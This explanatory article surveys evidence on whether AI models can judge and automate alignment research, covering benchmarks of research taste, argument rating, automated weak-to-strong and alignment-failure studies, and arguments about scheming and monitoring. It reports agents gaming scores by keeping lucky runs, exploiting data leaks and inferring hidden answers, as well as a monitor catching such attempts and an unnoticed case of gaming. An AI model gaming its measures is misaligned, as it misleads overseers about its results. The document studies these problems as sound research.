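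The scores depend heavily on a few proposals. Without those 40 pairs, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 falls from 56% to 40%, Fable 5 rises slightly to 62%, and the researchers' agreement falls to about 70%. The gap between the best model and the experts shrinks from 17 points to 8, and an 8-point gap on 52 pairs could easily be noise.

Fable 5's improvement with extra thinking is better evidence that it has some real ability. Its score rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, and from 46% to 58% in a harder format where it scored one proposal at a time. No other model improved in both formats. But the first rise amounts to 11 pairs, and when researchers test many models at several settings, one is likely to show a pattern like this by luck.

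Newer models don't consistently do better. Fable 5, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.5 all came out in June or July 2026, but so did Opus 5, which scored 51%, and three GPT-5.6 models, which scored 48% each. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, November 2026) reports a rerun on newer models, in which two others scored near chance. Because the pairs overlap, a low score may just reflect bad luck on a few proposals. But a model can also score below chance by consistently preferring proposals the researchers disliked, and the August results show some sign of this.

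### Order, literal answers and novelty

Some models judged the same pair differently when the two proposals swapped places. For each pair, the model gave a probability that one proposal was the preferred one. Reversing the order shifted this probability by an average of 4 percentage points for Fable 5 and 25 points for the most order-sensitive model. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, which removes any simple preference for the first or second position. Even so, models that were more sensitive to order tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.46 across the 19 models, which is only just statistically significant.

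Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. They were given the same instructions as the researchers, which were to judge each idea on its merits, not on how well it answered the question. Yet when both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations rested mainly on which one answered it better, compared with 5% when the proposals answered different questions.

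The effect on accuracy was large. On the 18 pairs that shared a question, the 19 models averaged 33%, well below chance. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the average rose to 47%. With the question visible, Fable 5 scored 31% on these pairs, but 69% on the 74 pairs that spanned different questions. The 69% would be impressive if it had come from a separate test, but it is the higher-scoring part of a result that was split after the scores were known.

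Answering a question literally may even count against a proposal. In one discussion, a researcher complained that an idea was "just executing the prompt". Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, which was more tractable and which was more novel. The models' judgments of importance correlated at 0.56 to 0.83 with their own preferences, but at only 0.07 to 0.23 with the researchers' choices. Their judgments of novelty were almost unrelated to their own preferences, but correlated at 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' choices.

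So a model might do better by choosing whichever proposal it considers more novel. If the novelty scores follow bell curves with equal spread, that rule would match the researchers on roughly 65% to 72% of the pairs, more than any model did in the main test. The models seem able to detect something the researchers valued, but seem to give it no weight when choosing. This pattern also comes from the same 92 overlapping pairs, so it needs testing on new ones. If it holds, it may reflect what researchers enjoy reading as much as which projects would succeed.

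Showing models examples of the researchers' earlier scores and comments didn't reliably help. Kimi K3 rose from 59% to 66%, but Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. In their explanations, models often relied on shallow rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like.

### Ten minutes per proposal

The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals alone and 60 minutes to discuss them. That comes to ten minutes per proposal, which is very little time to judge a project that would take two people four months. The models had no web search, so they couldn't check whether someone had already done the work. Both the researchers and the models might do much better with more time and better tools, but nobody knows which would improve more.

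In December 2025, Baig and colleagues slipped two AI-written proposals into the real selection round for the Fellows Program, where experts reviewed proposals quickly. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other last, and none of the selectors noticed that a model had written them. Baig and colleagues had picked the two from 40, so they weren't testing typical output. They think the 37th-place ranking partly shows that models can produce good proposals and partly reflects the limits of hurried review.

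The comparison between models and people is also uneven, because the researchers talked to each other and the models didn't. Before discussion, even strongly confident researchers agreed with their colleagues only 59% of the time, about as often as Fable 5 agreed with the final answers. The result therefore shows only that models trail researchers who have had a discussion. Extra thinking may be a fair substitute for a partner, since a reasoning model can argue both sides with itself, but it clearly helped only one model. Baig and colleagues didn't try letting several models discuss a pair.

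Another objection, from some people who worry about AI progress, is that a company could use a test of research judgment to train models to choose better capabilities projects, which would speed up the risks that safety research is meant to reduce. This danger seems small for now, for three reasons. Capabilities researchers already have many tasks with clear scores to train on. If training on one hard-to-check task transferred easily to others, models would probably be much better at such tasks already. And 92 pairs are far too few for much training, although Baig and colleagues still share them only with safety researchers who ask.

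The method, however, is easier to reuse than the data. Anyone collecting human preferences on a subjective task can record confidence and add a discussion. If larger collections follow, small size will no longer be a reassurance, and the case for building them will depend on whether they help safety research more than they help other work.

### Rating arguments instead of projects

Experts may agree more about the narrower question of whether a given criticism defeats a given argument. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) asked this question in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They were interested in conceptual questions, which have no accepted method of resolution but on which people can still make progress by arguing. For example, few philosophers expect to settle whether utilitarianism is true, but supporters and opponents can often agree that a particular objection to it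 is good.

Each item in the LMCA dataset is a short text that defends a position, together with a critique of it. The topics include AI safety, decision theory and ethics. Raters score the critique from 0 to 1 on seven criteria, including how central the point it attacks is to the position, how strongly it attacks that point, whether its claims are correct, and its overall quality.

One position is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and that all of her beliefs are true. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because a statement about what somebody believes is still factual, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. According to another critique, the moral claim is hidden in the second premise,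 which implies that we ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks we ought to do. The same raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

Four to six people rated the same 52 critiques, spent seven to eight hours in meetings about them, and revised their scores. Cooper and colleagues measured error as a weighted average gap between two sets of ratings, so 0 would be perfect agreement. Raters' first scores differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13, and their revised scores by 0.06 to 0.07. The best model at the time, GPT-5, differed by 0.17. Only three large disagreements remained among the raters, who came to agree on how strong a critique was even when they held opposite views about its conclusion.

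These comparisons favour the people, because each rater's own scores are part of the final average and the model's are not. Comparing two people directly is a cleaner check. On the 209 critiques that both Oesterheld and Cooper had rated, Oesterheld's scores differed from Cooper's first scores by 0.14, and GPT-5's differed from them by 0.21. Oesterheld's scores were still closer than the model's, but Oesterheld and Cooper had worked on the same project and rubric, and an outside philosopher might have disagreed with both.

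Models ranked critiques much better than random guessing did. When a model put two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, its error was the difference between their human scores. GPT-5's average error was 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. Turning on a model's "thinking" mode made little difference, and Claude Sonnet 4's error rose from 0.098 to 0.112 with it on. Cooper and colleagues guess that training on mathematics and code teaches a kind of reasoning that doesn't carry over to conceptual questions.

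Some of a model's score may also come from recognising the writing style of a critique rather than assessing its argument. The long critiques that the team wrote are almost always strong, while model-written ones are disproportionately weak.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version with 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. The project is a collaboration between Anthropic and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques, so one person's judgment dominates this benchmark even more than it dominates the ratings of the safety proposals. According to Epoch AI, a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100.

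LMCA makes up 60% of the index. Another 20% comes from a consistency test, which checks, for example, whether a model ever considers "A and B" more likely than A alone. The last 20% comes from 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, of which Fable 5 already answers 98% correctly. In August the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the index. Cooper and colleagues estimate that noise in the human ratings limits scores to about 91 on the index and 85 on LMCA. The best models' scores have risen steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect them to start approaching the LMCA limit in about a year.

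Opus 5's index score implies a correlation of at least 0.56 with the experts on LMCA, even if the model had perfect scores on the other two tests. If ratings follow a bell curve, Opus 5 would put two randomly chosen critiques in the same order as the experts at least 69% of the time. It scored 51% on pairs of safety proposals.

That contrast could be partly noise, since 51% on 92 overlapping pairs is compatible with moderate skill. LMCA also mixes excellent critiques with obviously bad ones from many sources, which makes high correlations easier to reach, whereas the safety proposals all came from one model, in one style, after several rounds of selection. But the tasks also call for different knowledge. A careful reader can see that a critique fails, while a researcher judging a proposal has to predict what the experiment will find. Differences in those predictions were the most common cause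 of the researchers' disagreements.

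## Safety research with and without a score

In two studies from 2026, AI agents outperformed human researchers on some alignment problems that have a score. In both, the agents could propose an idea, test it and see the result within hours. Whether these agents could choose well among projects without a score depends on how much of their success came from choosing well.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

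Developers train AI models partly on people's judgments of their answers. If future models understand things that their trainers don't, some of those judgments will be wrong, and the models may learn the mistakes. Researchers study this problem, called *weak-to-strong supervision*, by putting a small model in the trainer's place. The small model labels examples, often wrongly, and a larger model learns from the labels.

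The usual measure of success is the share of the performance gap recovered. Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time, and the larger one would reach 80% if it trained on correct labels. A method that gets the larger model to 75% with the faulty labels has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 0.75 of the gap.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026). The task was to learn which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

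The agents had several advantages over the people. They worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight hours a day for seven days would have worked 112. They could invent methods, whereas the people only tuned existing ones. They could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so some of the 0.97 may come from fitting the test.

Some agents gamed the score. They kept lucky runs, exploited patterns in the data that gave answers away, and worked out some hidden answers from changes in their score. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, but Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that they detected and disqualified the entries.

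People chose the problem, the data and the score. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the people had, instead of four times. Specific ideas that Claude had written in advance were much less useful than the vague directions, partly because many that sounded principled failed in practice.

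Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks. One recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, while the other recovered 0.75 in mathematics and made coding worse. They also tried a method when training Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, where it added half a point, well within the noise. That method wasn't the agents' best, having recovered 0.78 of the gap in the original task, and the researchers suspect they set it up badly. One failed trial is weak evidence that such methods can't work on production models.

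A bigger limitation is that Wen and colleagues needed the correct labels to calculate the recovered gap. Nobody will have correct labels for questions that are too hard for every available judge, which are the questions the experiment is meant to represent.

### Ten failures with benchmarks

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) covers problems closer to ordinary safety work. The ten failures it covers, including deception, flattery and leaking private information, already had public benchmarks. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train it out of a small model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

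The agents worked to improve results on three to five benchmarks at once. On each benchmark, they were measured by the share of the distance to a perfect result that they closed, and their score was the geometric mean of these shares. With only two benchmarks, closing 0.8 of the distance on one and 0.2 on the other would give a score of 0.4. Failing to improve on even one benchmark gives zero.

The agents made progress on all ten failures, and most of it carried over to measures they hadn't optimised. On a benchmark they never saw, the top method beat the untrained model for every failure. The gains also persisted on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all conversations where an auditing model generated new situations. Optimising a single benchmark didn't produce gains that generalised.

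The side effects may be larger than they appear. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability, but their samples were so small that a drop of less than about 11 points could pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and they contributed only about four ideas per failure, compared with roughly 150 agent methods. If both groups' ideas followed the same bell curve, the best of 150 would still be about 1.6 standard deviations better, on average, than the best of four. Chen and colleagues accept that this isn't a direct comparison.

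They also tested whether agents did better starting from a researcher's idea than from one they chose themselves. The source of the idea made no detectable difference in 30 runs of each kind, and giving five agents different human ideas didn't help either. This seems to conflict with the April study, in which separate starting directions mattered a lot. The newer agents began with a shared survey of the literature, which may have had the same effect as separate directions. They could also abandon a bad idea after one short experiment, so the first choice didn't matter much.

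Cheating was less common than in April, or at least less successful. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the flagged attempts were reruns of the same method, made in the hope of a lucky score, and none of them became the reported method.

In a final trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising the score on that same audit, so this wasn't a held-out test.

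### How far volume can replace judgment

Anthropic suggests that the volume of agents' ideas might compensate for a lack of taste. Under the formula for the gain from choosing the best of several projects, using a perfect score to choose from ten ideas gains 1.54 standard deviations over a random choice. In Baig and colleagues' study, one researcher's rating before discussion had a reliability of 0.1, so its validity was at most 0.32. With only such a rating as a guide, choosing the top-rated of a million ideas would gain no more than about 1.54 standard deviations.

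Trying many ideas can therefore replace judgment about which one to try, but only where something else reliably identifies the ones that work. Opus 4.8, whose agents beat the 28 researchers, matched experts' preferences on 55% of Baig and colleagues' safety proposals, which is too close to chance to distinguish from guessing. Hiding the score also roughly halved Opus 5.0's efficiency in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests. Cooper and colleagues quote a METR report that found agents exceptionally strong on problems where checking progress and trying many approaches take few resources.

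The two automated studies are good evidence that agents can carry out an alignment project once someone has chosen it and built a sound measure of success, but weak evidence that agents could choose the project or design the measure themselves.

### Why automating alignment may be harder than it looks

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, argue that agents could produce dangerously misleading safety research even if they aren't trying to deceive anyone. The argument, from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, has six steps:

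1. Automated alignment research has to produce an accurate estimate of the probability that the next AI model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden goal. The estimate must also be low enough to justify deploying the model.
2. This requires tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Researchers can't give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and see what happens, so they have to judge how much safer tests reveal. They also have to combine evidence that may have shared weaknesses, and decide which lines of research deserve effort.
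3. The resulting research will contain systematic errors that nobody notices, whether people or agents do it.
4. Agents' errors will be harder to notice. Training on reviewers' approval removes the errors that reviewers can see and leaves the others. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, share flaws because they are copies of one model, produce too much work to check, or use arguments that people can't follow.
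5. Most sciences correct their errors by trying again. In alignment, an error may come to light only after a dangerous model is in use.
6. Agents therefore have to do these tasks well the first time, and human approval can't teach them how. Developers could train agents on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over, or break hard tasks into parts that people can check, but both approaches have unsolved problems.

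The problem of combining evidence can arise even if every study is sound on its own terms. Suppose the chance that a model is scheming starts at 50%, and ten papers each double the odds that it isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to 0.1%. But suppose all ten depend on one assumption, and there is still a 10% chance that the assumption is false, which would make the papers worthless. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, which is 50 times higher.

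The claim that agents' errors will be harder to notice is the least certain step, because it is mostly a prediction. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many errors in today's AI-written research are relatively easy to catch, but some early evidence supports their prediction. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a run at the research group Arcadia Impact in which an agent spent some of its time gaming the measure, and a researcher who knew the task well didn't notice.

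One commenter on *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, objects that people will learn to discount AI-written research. Millions of AI-written papers might then change people's minds only as much as thousands of human papers would, so the main harm would be lost productivity instead of false confidence. This is plausible, but while discounting can keep a company from underestimating the risk, it can't supply the evidence the company would need to show that the risk is low.

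In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) offers a better reply, which is to automate the experimental part of alignment research first. People are fairly good at evaluating experimental work, and agents could do a huge amount of it to test and improve the methods for checking the other parts. The two automated studies support the first half of this plan, since agents can already do useful experimental work. The second half is harder to support because researchers can reliably test checking methods only on models they can still judge, and someone has to decide whether the results will hold for more capable ones. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that anyone can make that decision reliably.

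### Where capabilities research has it easier

Three obstacles make alignment research hard to judge, and capabilities research shares them to different degrees.

Safety researchers sometimes can't check an outcome because the only direct test would be too dangerous to run. Capabilities researchers mostly avoid this problem because they have benchmarks, and a company can later see whether customers will pay for the result. But capabilities researchers also have no score for judging which benchmark is worth improving.

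Other outcomes come too late to guide the work. Chen and colleagues note that some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. An agent with 48 hours can try at most 96 methods if each takes 30 minutes, but only one if each takes two days. Capabilities research also has slow outcomes. An idea that helps a small model may fail in a large training run that takes months. A company can usually recover from that and try again, but an alignment failure in a very capable model might be irreversible.

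Finally, judges may share a mistaken assumption. A comment on the LessWrong summary gives an example from finance. Before 2008, analysts who priced bundles of mortgages estimated the risks using data from a period when house prices had only risen. Each pricing model made sense under that assumption, so comparing more of them wouldn't have revealed the mistake. Copies of one AI model could have the same problem. If their errors correlate at 0.5, the average of a thousand copies is only about as accurate as the average of two independent judges.

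Capabilities researchers can also share mistakes, and a whole field may neglect a good method for years. But a rival who tries the method can prove the others wrong with a benchmark score, whereas an alignment researcher who rejects the common view often has only an argument to offer.

### Tests with known answers

Bowkis and colleagues propose testing agents on projects that finished after the agents' training data ended, so that the outcomes are already known to researchers but not to the agents. An agent would get the notes, code and results up to some point, and researchers would compare how well it and people continued the work. Anthropic's test on moments when researchers had taken a wrong turn is an early version. All such tests can include only questions with a known answer, so an agent might do well on them and badly on the questions that alignment researchers still can't settle.

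Another remedy is to plant a flaw in a sound plan, so that the test designer knows the right answer without running the experiment. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) does this with experiments from leading machine learning conferences. Each of its 1,858 pairs contains a description of a real experiment and a copy with one damaging change, which typically affects only 2% of the text. In about a fifth of the pairs, the altered experiment varies something else along with the method it is testing, so nobody could tell which of the two caused the result.

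Claude Opus 5 picked the sound design over the flawed one in both orders 77.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The older Opus 4.6 scored 43%, although it was right about 66% of the time when each order was counted separately. When models were right in only one order, the sound design usually came first in that order. In these cases, the more capable models named the planted flaw in more than 86% of their explanations for the correct choice. They could therefore find the flaw, but still chose the flawed design when the two were swapped.

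Models also tended to prefer flawed designs when they looked more specific, open or conventional. One model favoured a design that leaked information because its description disclosed the leak, while the original design left that detail unspecified. A grant reviewer impressed by a well-documented plan could make the same mistake.

Even a perfect judge might score below 100%, because a check by graduate-level reviewers suggests that about 86% of the pairs are valid. Ebadian and colleagues also removed the pairs that a panel of models found easy, so models score lower than they would on typical planted flaws. They don't report how often human researchers pick the sound design.

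Planting flaws in a plan is useful for testing whether a model can check plans, a skill any automated alignment project will need. But a sound experiment can still be a waste of time, so the test is of little use for judging which project to choose. It also can't reveal an assumption that everyone shares, because a person or model has to recognise a flaw before planting it.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest a further test using tasks that specialists can judge but other people can't. Non-specialists would supervise an agent using a checking method, and the specialists' answers would show whether the method had led the non-specialists to the right conclusion. This imitates people supervising an AI that knows more than they do. Both this test and Cooper and colleagues' expert ratings of arguments rely on the experts being right.

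When specialists are wrong, the correction may have to come from outside their field. The commenter who described the mortgage models also mentions some aircraft in the 1980s and 1990s that flew into the ground while their autopilots did exactly what the specification required. Engineers had been checking whether the automation met its specification, and human-factors researchers had to point out that pilots could misunderstand what it was doing. A benchmark based on the engineers' agreement would have marked the human-factors researchers wrong.
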